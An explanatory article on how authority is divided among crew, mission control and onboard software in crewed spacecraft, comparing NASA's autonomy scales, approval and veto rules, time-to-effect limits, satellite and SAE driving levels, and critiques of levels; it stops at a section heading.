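# Levels of autonomy and operating envelopes for software aboard crewed spacecraft

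## Crew, ground and software as controllers of a spacecraft

The crew, mission control (the flight controllers on Earth and their computers) and the software on board can all control a crewed spacecraft. Usually all three are at work at the same time. For example, an astronaut may be steering while software maintains the cabin pressure and controllers in Houston monitor both. The arrangement may be different an hour later.

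Engineers choose a level of autonomy and an operating envelope for each function. A function is one separable job, such as pointing the vehicle, isolating a leak or declaring an abort (a forced early return to save the crew). The level of autonomy is a grade for how humans and software divide the job, and the operating envelope is the set of conditions in which that division holds.

Crew, ground and software can divide a single task between them, with one monitoring, another deciding and a third acting. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski were NASA engineers designing a flight-management system for the Orbital Space Plane, a proposed crewed vehicle. They found that a single answer to how autonomous the system should be was no use to them, and in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* they broke the control of a vehicle into four steps: monitor, analyse, decide and act.

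### Turning the vehicle

Attitude, the direction in which a spacecraft points, is a good example of shared control because it has to be changed so often. On Artemis II, the NASA mission that took four people around the Moon in the Orion capsule in April 2026, the crew, the ground and the software each had a part in controlling it.

Astronauts turn Orion with a right-hand controller and read the data they need from three display screens, as NASA explained before the Artemis II tests. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns steering the spacecraft this way for 41 minutes in deep space, trying two thruster modes. They watched its motion, chose where to point it and gave the commands.

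Even so, they did not operate the thruster valves individually. NASA (2023), in its technical standard for human rating (certification that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people), says that a crew member probably could not operate the individual valves that meter propellant to an engine. The crew can instead use a throttle that combines many valve movements. The minimum form of manual control in the standard lets the crew bypass automated guidance and command the flight control system directly, so machines still do much of the work when the crew flies by hand.

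Mission control's role varied during the Artemis II flight. About three hours after launch, the crew switched Orion to manual mode for a first piloting test while controllers only monitored (NASA, 2026). A week later, the crew were due to centre a target in a window and then turn the spacecraft until its tail faced the Sun. Mission managers cancelled the turn because they wanted to keep the vehicle steady while they evaluated data from a propulsion test, according to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*. The ground can also operate the spacecraft directly, as the human-rating standard requires that people be able to control it remotely wherever the mission depends on remote control, or where it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.

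Software can run the whole control loop. According to NASA, Orion backed away from a spent rocket stage with an automated burn after the crew had manoeuvred around it by hand for about 70 minutes. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes how software might detect and respond to a failure during a turn. A monitor compares the vehicle's rotation rate with the rate the manoeuvre should produce. If the vehicle is turning too slowly, the cause may be a thruster valve stuck shut, debris in a propellant line or a closed isolation valve further upstream. Switching to another set of thrusters can deal with all of these faults, so the monitor does not need to identify which one occurred.

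Software "decides" here only in the sense that it applies an engineer's choice, made long before launch, of what rate counts as too slow. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, similarly defines an observer of a system as either a human or an algorithm that contains the engineering judgement of the humans who made it. Giving a function to software therefore means relying on a judgement that someone made earlier, with time to think but without seeing the actual situation, whereas the crew would make that judgement at the time, perhaps in a hurry.

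### Automation, and autonomy from whom

Automation means that a machine carries out a task, regardless of who decided to do it. Autonomy is the freedom to decide and act without outside direction, and the term means little unless it is clear whose direction is meant. When an astronaut presses a button to start a long sequence of thruster firings, the sequence is automated, but the software has no autonomy from the crew. A crew that rearranges its own working day without asking Houston has some autonomy from Earth, and needs no automation to do so. *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses "astronaut autonomy" in this sense, to mean the crew's ability to work more independently of mission control.

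Under the definition in NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018), a system has autonomy if it can reach its goals without outside control. The system may consist of humans, machines or any combination of the two. The taxonomy also separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may use but does not need.

Automated systems are also commonly distinguished from autonomous ones by whether they make choices. *Frontiers of Engineering* (National Academies, 2011) describes an automated system as one that follows a script, perhaps a sophisticated one, and makes no choices for itself. This distinction works well enough for a robotic probe but is less helpful when people are on board. An abort system that fires when a sensor reading crosses a fixed threshold follows a very short script, yet it can carry the crew away from the rocket without their confirmation. In deciding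 who holds authority, that lack of confirmation matters more than how sophisticated the program is.

NASA's human-rating documents use "autonomous" in a narrower sense than any of these. In the 2023 standard, "automated" means controlled automatically rather than by a human. "Autonomous" means that the space system can perform operations independently of any Earth-based system, without communicating with mission control or receiving real-time support from it. The definition does not mention the crew, so an astronaut operating a valve by hand can satisfy NASA's requirement for autonomous operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic.

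*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which covers vehicles such as lunar landers, uses the clearer term "autonomous-from-Earth". The rules that govern Orion still use the older term, "autonomous", which invites confusion even within NASA. *HR-39*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, reproduces the official definition of "autonomous", but its guidance requires something different, a vehicle that can make itself safe without crew or ground intervention. An astronaut closing a valve meets the definition but not the guidance, because the astronaut could be unconscious when the valve needs closing.

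Most of the numbered scales that grade levels of autonomy measure something else again: how much a machine does without a human. On a crewed vehicle that human is often an astronaut, so a high grade usually means autonomy from the crew. A vehicle can score high on one kind of autonomy and low on the other:

- A crew steering by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, is fully autonomous from Earth for that function. The vehicle has hardly any autonomy from its crew.
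- When mission control commands a turn while the crew sleep, the vehicle needs nothing from the people on board. It depends entirely on Earth.

Some functions must work without the crew or the ground. Bayt requires that a lander, once it has begun its climb from the lunar surface, be able to finish the manoeuvre without crew help or outside communication, because the acceleration may leave the astronauts briefly unable to act, or too slow, and the radio link may fail. The crew still keep their authority, since they may override the sequence and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

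Frank (2014), in *Autonomous Mission Operations Roadmap*, turned the distinction into two design questions. Designers first ask which responsibilities belong on the ground and which on the vehicle, then whether the crew or the onboard automation should handle those on the vehicle. Frank added that the ground's share must also be split between flight controllers and their automated systems, and that the right answers may change during a mission.

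### Approval, veto and override

A human can hold three powers over an action by software. With approval, or crew confirmation, the software does not act until a crew member says yes. With a veto, the software announces an action and carries it out after a limited time, the veto window, unless somebody stops it. With an override, a human takes control away from the software or reverses something it has done or is doing. Proud and colleagues distinguished the three in their descriptions of how a computer might act, and treated override as a power that remains after the software has acted.

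Under both approval and veto rules, a person sees a proposed action before it happens. If nobody responds, an approval rule stops the action, while a veto rule lets it go ahead. For each function, the designer has to decide which outcome is safer if the crew are asleep, busy with another alarm or hurt. For a tank vent, this means comparing the harm of venting by mistake with the harm of failing to vent a tank that is about to burst, which are not equally bad.

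A different weakness of override is that it works only while the software's action can still be stopped or reversed. An astronaut can stop an unwanted turn halfway and turn the vehicle back, but no command can reattach a capsule to its rocket once the abort system has pulled it off. NASA requires that crews be able to override high-level automation, except where switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic.

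People want these powers partly because detectors make mistakes. Johnson and colleagues point out that every new failure detector can itself fail, and that a false alarm makes the vehicle respond to a problem that does not exist. Depending on the response, the vehicle can lose spare equipment or even the mission. Moving the alarm threshold further from normal behaviour reduces false alarms but means that more real failures are missed. A person who checks the proposal before it takes effect might catch some of the false alarms, but checking takes time.

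### Time to effect

The time available to respond depends on the fault. Time to effect is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if there is no response. The 2012 NASA handbook has a near-synonym, "time to criticality", which it defines as the time failure effects take to spread from the original failure to the critical failure effect. An effect is critical if it irrevocably compromises one of the system's objectives. Bayt uses both terms.

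Johnson and colleagues give the condition that any response has to meet: it must finish before the failure compromises the goal that it protects, and every delay in the loop counts. Written out, with $T$ for the time to effect,

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < T$$

Whether people can approve or veto an action by the software depends partly on how much time is left for the decision. In a hypothetical case, a failed thruster will spin a vehicle out of control within 30 seconds. Detection takes 3 seconds, diagnosis 2 and the switch to spare thrusters 5, which leaves just under 20 seconds for the decision. An astronaut already at the displays can probably read a message and approve it in that time, but one who has to wake up and float across the cabin cannot. The software could instead wait 15 seconds for a veto before acting, though it would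 use all 15 whenever nobody objected. Flight controllers would have to make their decision in the same 20 seconds, minus the radio signal's round trip, which takes seconds from the Moon and many minutes from Mars.

If the time to effect is shortened to 12 seconds, only two seconds remain, which is too little for the crew to approve the software's action or usefully veto it. The software must act at once for there to be any response, and the crew can only override it afterward. The time they have to do so is the time before the software's action, if wrong, causes irreversible harm.

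Software can also be too slow. If a fault strikes every copy of the same program at once, the only remedy may be to restart the flight computers, and Bayt warns that in some phases of flight a restart may take longer than the time to effect. Where no controller can react in time, he calls for designers to rely on robust hardware, achieved through wider margins and stricter testing. If a hazard develops slowly enough and the crew have a return vehicle at hand, control of the hazard may not need to be autonomous from Earth, because the crew can go home.

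### Where authority has sat

Ground controllers held most of the decision-making power in the Apollo programme. Proud and colleagues attribute this to computers that were slow and short of memory, and to President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the 1960s, which left no time to improve them. People made any new plans a flight needed, and the astronauts depended on flight controllers when things went wrong, as on Apollo 13. The Space Shuttle had no such deadline, but most decisions stayed with the ground. NASA was trying hard to keep costs down, so changing its flight operations would have been too expensive, and onboard computers still could not do much of the work.

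Both choices made sense given the computers and budgets of the day, and both programmes flew close enough to Earth for crew and ground to converse by radio. Neither choice rested on a finding that people on Earth make better decisions. Some engineers nevertheless took the arrangement as evidence that more onboard decision-making was unnecessary, because flights were few and short and the human team could handle most problems. Proud and colleagues, who were building the kind of system they were defending, answered that many decisions on which survival depends must be made within a split second. They added that the vehicles of their day already had some autonomy, whatever people called it.

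More than one party can hold authority over the same function, and launch is the clearest case. The 2023 standard requires a crewed system to monitor its rocket during ascent and to start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because of how quickly such a failure can take effect. It also requires that the crew and ground control each be able to start the abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Any of the three can act without waiting for the others.

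Letting software start an abort during ascent is easy to justify, because the decision must be made within seconds and the alternative is an explosion. Most other functions are harder to judge. For the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion, Johnson and colleagues counted more than 16,000 ways something could fail. They reduced these to about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission and threaten the crew, and then to just over 100 cases whose results varied with the phase of flight. No single rule for the whole vehicle could suit them all, so designers have to decide for each function whether software may perform it without crew confirmation, and under what conditions.

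## Scales that grade how much a function is delegated to software

Engineers usually use a numbered scale to record how much of a function software may perform, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. At level 5 on the best-known list, a computer waits for a human to approve its proposal. At level 5 on NASA's scale for crewed vehicles, it goes ahead unless a human stops it. At level 5 on a scale for satellites published in 2025, a spacecraft draws up its own mission.

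### Sheridan's ten degrees of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied the control of robots from a distance, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a task. Proud and colleagues took the list from his 1992 book on telerobotics and used it as a starting point for NASA's scale. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The human does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
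3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to tell the human.
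10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

At level 5, the computer acts only after the crew confirms. Level 6 instead gives the crew a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the crew learns about the action. The list does not specify whether the crew can still override it.

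Proud and colleagues noticed that Sheridan had combined two scales. Levels 2 to 4 are about who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 are about how the computer executes it. A single level therefore can't describe some ordinary arrangements. If an astronaut chooses a new orbit unaided and software then fires the engines in the right sequence without further input, the computer's share of the decision is level 1 and its share of the execution is about level 7.

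Many of Sheridan's examples have a person commanding a remote machine. Proud and colleagues thought this arrangement did not exactly match a crewed vehicle, though it was relevant to flight controllers on the ground.

### A separate grade for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage has its own level of automation. For carbon dioxide in a cabin, software might sample the air and predict when the gas will pass a safe limit, both without human help. It might then suggest which air scrubber to start and leave an astronaut to press the switch. This design has a high level of automation at the first two stages, a medium level at the third and a low level at the fourth.

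Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose those levels by their effect on people, because automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. They proposed judging a design first by human workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The four stages closely match the steps into which Proud and colleagues had divided the control of a vehicle. They took the labels for their scale from the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which John Boyd, an American air force colonel, devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. Boyd's loop also allows for feedback, in which a decision leads to another look at the data instead of an action, and for control that continues in the background. A vehicle's guidance software keeps flying the programmed trajectory until a person or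 the flight manager intervenes, so the flight manager would never have to act on a flawless flight.

NASA's scale has eight levels and a column for each of the four stages. At level 1 the human does all the work, and at level 8 the computer does it all. The columns describe quite different things in between:

- **Observe** covers gathering and filtering data. At level 3 the computer displays everything unsorted, and at level 6 it filters and prioritises the display. At level 7 the human sees only a sign that the program is running.
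- **Orient** covers analysis and prediction. Up to level 4 the human is responsible for interpreting the data. From level 5 the computer interprets them, and from level 7 it shows its results selectively or not at all.
- **Decide** covers ranking the options. Human and computer both rank them at levels 3 and 4, but the human's ranking prevails at level 3 and the computer's at level 4. At level 7 the computer shows a short list without its reasons.

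The "act" column matters most for authority. The right-hand column below is an addition, which follows from NASA's definitions.

| Level | Act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a human can carry out the decision. | Nothing happens. |
| 2 | A human carries it out, and the computer stands by for contingencies. | Nothing happens, unless the computer steps in as backup. |
| 3 | The computer acts once a human approves. | Nothing happens. |
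| 4 | The computer acts unless a human vetoes within a time set in advance. | The computer acts when the time is up. |
| 5 | The computer acts unless a human vetoes within a time that depends on the situation. | The computer acts when the time is up. |
| 6 | The computer acts, informs the human and accepts an override afterwards. | The computer has already acted. |
| 7 | The computer acts, informs the human only if the situation requires it and accepts an override afterwards. | The computer has already acted. |
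| 8 | The computer acts and allows no human interaction. | The computer has already acted. |

Level 3 is the last level at which the software needs the crew's confirmation to perform a function. At level 4, it proceeds unless the crew vetoes it. This step changes the outcome more than any other on the scale, but the level numbers don't reflect that. Proud and colleagues tried to make the steps roughly equal, yet moving from level 4 to level 5 changes only how the software sets the length of the veto window. They also grouped levels 3 to 5 as those at which the computer "operates with human interaction", a description that covers both approval and veto.

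Even specialists can blur the line between software that waits for approval and software that acts unless vetoed. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts NASA's scale for fleets of uncrewed naval boats and names each level. At level 4, the human selects a task from the computer's proposals, but the computer goes ahead with its own choice if the human takes too long. For dangerous actions, the paper first describes this level as execution only after human approval. Its more detailed design, under the heading "human-approved execution", also permits execution once the veto time runs out. A captain who relied on that heading would expect the boat not to act without a reply. On a spacecraft, it is safer to state next to the level number what the software does when nobody answers.

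Crewed vehicles mostly cannot use level 8, the top of the "act" column, because it permits no override and NASA's human-rating standard generally requires that capability. The level chosen in one column can also limit the usefulness of another. An astronaut can override an action at level 6, but if the underlying "observe" function runs at level 8, the computer displays none of the data needed to judge whether to do so.

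### Choosing a level with a questionnaire

A scale describes a design without showing which level is right. Proud and colleagues searched the literature up to 2002 for a way to choose one while a vehicle was still on paper. They found tests for finished machines, such as obstacle courses and strategy games, and a general assumption that complete autonomy was the goal. So they built their own tool, modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale, with which test pilots turn their opinion of an aircraft's handling into a rating. It has four steps:

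1. Split the system into functions and label each one observe, orient, decide or act.
2. Answer 35 questions about each function, most of them on a five-point scale from low to high.
3. Convert the answers into two numbers. The *trust limit* is the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the *cost/benefit limit* is the level at which its benefits best repay its costs.
4. Design the function to the lower number, or work to raise that number and repeat the assessment.

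An early version of the tool merged all the answers into a single level. The team abandoned this because it hid whether the limit came from trust or from cost/benefit. People will not use a system they distrust, even if it is efficient, and a system they fully trust may still cost more than it is worth. Tests and training can raise the trust limit, but the cost/benefit limit rises only if engineers make the function cheaper or more useful.

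Many of the trust questions are about whether a person could understand the software well enough to correct it. In one example, the computer must choose a landing site during a launch abort. An engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer currently selects Morón in Spain. A human who knows that the engine will keep running until then, and that secondary engines will add thrust, can see that Zaragoza is the better choice. The computer selects Zaragoza 20 seconds later. If people must keep guessing what the computer "really meant", the function is hard to automate.

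Another question is how familiar the output will feel. The team knew of a tool that expressed the reachability of a landing site as a single number to compare with 1. Controllers, who were used to judging aborts by velocity, never came to trust the tool.

The cost/benefit questions cover the expected amount of code, the effort of verifying it, the time available to perform the function and how bored a human would be doing it. Proud and colleagues deliberately mixed questions where a "high" answer favours more autonomy with questions where a "low" answer does, to make it harder for people to fill in the form to get the result they want.

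The following example uses invented scores to apply the method to an air leak in one module of a spacecraft. The tool produces decimals but the scale has only whole numbers, so the last column shows the results rounded down.

| Function | Stage | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Design level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the air pressure | Observe | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Work out which module is leaking | Orient | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4 |
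| Choose which valve to close | Decide | 3.9 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Close the valve | Act | 3.4 | 6.1 | 3 |

With these scores, the computer filters the pressure readings and displays the important ones. It analyses them to help locate the leak, but a human interprets the result, because software that could do the whole job would need too much code and verification. The human and the computer each rank the valves, and the human's ranking prevails. The computer closes the chosen valve once an astronaut approves.

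Suppose a series of successful tests raises the trust limit for closing the valve, a score built from opinions, from 3.4 to 4.2. The design level becomes 4, so the software no longer needs crew confirmation and may close the valve unless someone vetoes in time.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. If the leak will empty the module in two minutes while the crew sleep, level 3 cannot work, regardless of how much anyone trusts the software. The tool includes a question about how much time is available, but the answer counts only towards the cost/benefit limit. Urgency can raise the 6.1 but not the 3.4, which determines the design. Engineers therefore need to check the chosen level separately against the time to effect. If the level fails, they have to establish more trust in the software or redesign the hardware so that the hazard develops more slowly.

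### What the scores showed

Proud and colleagues published sample scores for 137 functions. Functions used during ascent tended to score higher than those used in other phases of flight, which they attributed to the lack of time. In their table, the final score averages about 5.5 for the 23 ascent functions and 4.2 for the 33 functions used in orbit. The highest score, 6.87, is for commanding the engine burns that put the vehicle into orbit, and the lowest, 2.88, is for diagnosing what a degraded system means for the mission.

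The reason for stopping at a given level also differed by phase. Trust determined the final score for 21 of the 23 ascent functions, while costs and benefits determined it for 23 of the 33 orbital functions. More testing might therefore justify more delegation during ascent, but it would not have been enough for most of the orbital functions, because automating them further was a poor use of money.

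The team reported that "decide" functions tended to be the least autonomous in every phase, and explained that NASA had always left most decisions to people, so delegating them would require the greatest increase in trust. The scores support this finding when "decide" functions are compared with "orient" and "act" functions. The finding is doubtful for "observe" functions, because 29 of the 30 scored exactly 4.00, which is below the average for "decide". Those functions range from launch weather data to fuel gauges and navigation sensors, so their identical scores probably come from the scoring formula.

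The scores also depend directly on past practice, because one of the trust questions is how autonomously the function has already run on a crewed vehicle. A function that no vehicle has ever performed is rated low. This tends to lower the trust limit for decisions that NASA has always given to people. The caution is reasonable in a safety tool, but it makes the low scores for "decide" functions weak evidence that people make those decisions better.

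Most importantly, nobody had yet calibrated the scoring by checking that a 5 from the questionnaire corresponded to a 5 on the scale. Proud and colleagues therefore recommended using the results mainly to see which functions leaned towards more autonomy than others. They also worried about respondents' personal biases, and suggested averaging the answers of several users with different backgrounds. Calibration matters in the invented example because an error of less than one level around the boundary between 3 and 4 determines whether the crew must give approval.

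### The same scale applied to Orion

NASA revised the questionnaire for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which became Orion, and named the new version the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT). *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) describes its most useful change, a second scale. The eight automation levels still describe how work is divided between humans and computers, while five new autonomy levels describe how it is divided between the ground and the vehicle, including its crew. If an astronaut navigates by hand without help from Houston, the function can now score 5 for autonomy and 1 for automation, a distinction the older tool could not record.

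In 2005 NASA used FLOAAT to write requirements for rendezvous and docking. Early requirements stated only that the vehicle's systems "shall decide" something, without specifying who would decide. The study produced 21 requirements that did specify this. For several decisions, the human and the computer both rank the options, and the computer's ranking takes precedence. This is level 4 in the "decide" column, which does not by itself permit the computer to act.

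Hart then built prototype software for two such decisions, which Shuttle flight controllers had been making at level 2 with computers as tools. One decision was how late a particular engine burn could start before the Shuttle had to abandon it. A controller would run a trajectory program repeatedly with increasing delays, until the predicted path came too close to the space station or used too much propellant. Hart's prototype found the limit in about five seconds, recommended one of two ways of making the late burn and displayed the data behind its recommendation. A person could still check and replace the result, so Hart judged that the prototype had reached level 4.

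The other decision was whether to postpone the burn that starts the final approach. Hart's software rated, from 0 to 10, how seriously the vehicle's predicted position departed from the plan. But the rating depended on how accurate the navigation was, and a human had to judge that. A recent dump of waste water, for instance, might have nudged the vehicle without the navigation data reflecting it yet. Someone also had to weigh the rating against how busy the crew were. The software handled part of the decision at level 4, but Hart graded the whole decision at level 2.

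Hart concluded that FLOAAT's recommendations were reasonably accurate, but he tried only two functions, and one of them missed its recommended level. He had also picked functions for which a workable technique was likely to exist, which made success more likely. Building a function at level 4 proves that level 4 is feasible, but he ran no trials with crews and controllers to test whether it is safer or more efficient than level 3. His most useful finding may be the failure, which showed that a function whose inputs exist only as a person's judgement is hard to automate even where everyone would trust the result. The questionnaire had overlooked this.

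The plans for Orion's rendezvous combined different levels of automation. Ruiz and Hart's *A Comparison between Orion Automated and Space Shuttle Rendezvous Techniques* describes a master program that would follow a stored timeline and start attitude manoeuvres and calculations that Shuttle crews had started by hand. Before a critical event such as an engine burn, the program would typically pause for a crew member's authority to proceed, which is level 3 in the "act" column. Close to the station, the computer would steer the vehicle but the crew could take over, which is closer to level 6. NASA's slides on Orion's guidance system attribute this wider automation to the mission requirements. NASA had long automated ascent and entry heavily, even on the Shuttle, because they were so time-critical, and the requirement for automated docking and return from orbit extended automation to every major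 phase.

Levels can also apply to units smaller than a function, and people can change them during a mission. In Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues' *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, each step of a written procedure is set to manual, consent or automated. A person performs manual steps, software performs automated steps, and software performs consent steps after a person agrees. Users may change the settings until the procedure begins, within limits that the procedure's writers based on the flight rules. The procedure already contains instructions for both human and machine, so NASA does not have to recertify it when a setting changes.

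Schreckenghost and colleagues tried this scheme on a detailed simulation of the space station's power system, in which a switch had tripped. They ran the repair procedure once by hand and once with some steps automated. Writing the automated steps required knowledge missing from the existing procedures, such as what must be true before a step can begin, which operators had learned in training and nobody had written down. The scheme has no veto setting, so at a consent step the software never acts unless someone approves. This makes the scheme easy to understand, but it also prevents the software from going ahead by default during a slow hazard, when a sleeping crew might prefer that it did.

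### One number for a whole spacecraft

Scales for satellites usually grade the vehicle as a whole. The European Space Agency has four levels for how a spacecraft executes its mission. At the lowest level, controllers run the spacecraft from the ground and it protects only its own immediate safety. At the second, it follows a schedule sent from the ground. At the third, it also responds to events with stored procedures, and at the highest it works towards goals and revises its own plan. ISO (2026), a draft standard for spacecraft owners, also includes autonomy levels, in an annex on uncrewed spacecraft that incorporates a separate standard from 2023. Neither scheme has to account for a crew. The human in these levels is on the ground, so a higher level means more autonomy from Earth.

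Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5 to resemble the levels for driving automation. They wanted a common language for lawmakers, officials and the public. Their definitions cover two different jobs, which the table below separates.

| Level | Dealing with faults | Planning the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0, basic controllability | The spacecraft can put itself into a safe mode; the ground does the rest. | The ground plans and commands everything. |
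| 1, ground systems assistance | The spacecraft also reports its own view of its condition. | The ground plans and commands everything. |
| 2, advanced assistance | The spacecraft proposes remedies, and the ground initiates them. | The ground plans and commands everything. |
| 3, partial automation | The spacecraft carries out remedies without approval. | The spacecraft proposes plans for the ground to approve. |
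| 4, full automation | The spacecraft carries out remedies without approval. | The spacecraft makes and executes plans, then reports. |
| 5, autonomous | The spacecraft carries out remedies without approval. | The spacecraft also sets the aims of its mission and reports on request. |

At level 3, the software is fully free to act on faults but needs approval for mission plans. In NASA's "act" column, these functions would rate roughly 6 and 3, respectively. Even a spacecraft at level 0 enters safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits for help, without approval. The single number works as a label because satellites tend to gain these abilities in a similar order, starting with self-protection, but it would mislead an engineer who needed to know whether a given action required approval.

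Baker and Phillips acknowledged this limitation. They regard autonomy as a continuous range, left mission complexity for later work and described the levels as a starting point for a more detailed design method. A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), keeps the six levels for groups of satellites but defines a separate set for ground stations. A satellite's level does not indicate how automated its control room is, because a highly automated control room can command a simple satellite.

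Rating a whole crewed vehicle with one number hides differences between its functions. If a capsule's abort system fires without approval (level 6) and its tank vent waits for approval (level 3), the average is 4.5, which suggests software that acts unless vetoed and describes neither function. Using the highest level would imply that the vent opens without approval, and using the lowest would imply that an astronaut has to approve an abort. A single number also cannot show that a function runs at different levels in different phases of flight, or whether the human involved is an astronaut or a controller.

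### Do levels mislead designers?

Some critics want to abandon levels altogether, even for single functions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the department's studies of levels of autonomy in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It found the studies of little help in design because they focused on the machine, when the important problem was how people and machines would work together. The board recommended replacing levels with a framework for deciding who should perform which functions at each stage of a mission.

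Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, objected that autonomy has more than one dimension. A machine may be able to look after itself without having permission to do so, and vice versa. A level in the "act" column records only the permission. Software that closes valves without needing approval stays at level 6 even if it often closes the wrong one, so a high level does not mean that the software works well.

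In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about levels of automation, beginning with a paper by David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who wanted to keep the levels but refine them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that researchers had already had 65 years to prove the idea's value. Their main complaint was that levels are supposed to help designers predict how people will perform under each arrangement, but they had seen little sign that this works for complex tasks. The leading review of experiments covered 18 studies, only four of which had used participants other than students. Across those four and their own study of nuclear plant operators, the correlations between level and human performance were mostly zero.

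Some practitioners had also found levels unhelpful. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based their cockpit policies on a simple series of levels. Pilots could switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on separately, and the many possible combinations did not fit a single scale from low to high. Several airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

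According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defended levels but conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results. He still thought levels were handy and the best aid researchers could currently offer designers, and he warned against discarding them without a replacement. He cited the driving industry's adoption of a scale as a sign that practitioners found levels useful, and proposed more detailed models to improve their predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is no reason to rely on a poor predictor in safety-critical design. They also doubted that more detail would help, since the concept itself might be at fault.

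Levels can also be defended as a shared vocabulary. Van Tuijn and colleagues developed their named levels so that engineers, commanders and policy-makers could discuss the same design. They showed two naval experts one interface built entirely at level 4 and another built entirely at level 6, and found no clear preference that held in every situation. A version that mixed levels across the four stages, judged by two other experts, was better received. With so few experts the result is modest, but it agrees with the airlines' experience that a single level for everything fits badly.

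For a spacecraft designer, the critics' evidence counts most heavily against using a level to predict how well a crew will perform. A level can also serve as a specification, as in NASA's 21 rendezvous requirements. A rule such as "the software shall not fire the engine until a crew member approves" is clear even if no one can predict the crew's workload. The airlines' objection is also weaker against a scale that grades each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning feared that such scales would describe unique situations without yielding general rules. That would be a failure for a general theory of human performance, but an engineer with about a hundred failure cases to settle on one rocket can accept it, because each case needs its own description anyway.

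A level used as a specification still leaves important questions open. Jamieson and Skraaning faced several while planning highly automated nuclear plants and found no guidance in research on levels. These included whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that communicates on behalf of them all, and whether one crew member should handle the exchange or everyone should be able to follow it. Level 3 in NASA's "act" column requires "human approval". A requirement for a crew of four must still establish which of them may give it, whether one approval is enough, and whether a controller in Houston may respond in their place.

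## Operational design domains and automation levels in driving

Carmakers describe an automated driving feature by its level and its operational design domain (ODD), the driving industry's term for an operating envelope. Their levels measure something different from NASA's. Software at level 3 in NASA's "act" column needs a person's approval before it acts, while Level 3 software in a car drives without needing approval, and the person behind the wheel must take over when the software reaches its limits.

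SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, first issued the scale in January 2014 as standard J3016. The scale largely adopted the levels of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level for full automation.

### The driving task and the six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) begins with the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination or departure time, so a robotaxi can reach a high level even though it goes only where a passenger sends it. Baker and Phillips' levels for satellites, by contrast, rise as the spacecraft takes over planning its mission.

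SAE treats the fallback as a separate job, which begins when a failure stops the system from driving properly or when the car leaves its ODD. A person responsible for the fallback can continue driving or bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A system responsible for the fallback must be able to reach that condition by itself.

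| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
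| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The latest revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) keeps the six levels but describes them in plainer language. Level 4, for example, is now described as "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the formal definitions.

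Level 3 is the most awkward level for the human, who may stop watching the road but must respond to the system's requests to take over. They must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for one.

Some Level 3 systems can stop the car safely without help in certain circumstances, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder alongside. A system that cannot do so whenever necessary remains at Level 3, because its design still relies on a person.

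### Why the level belongs to a feature

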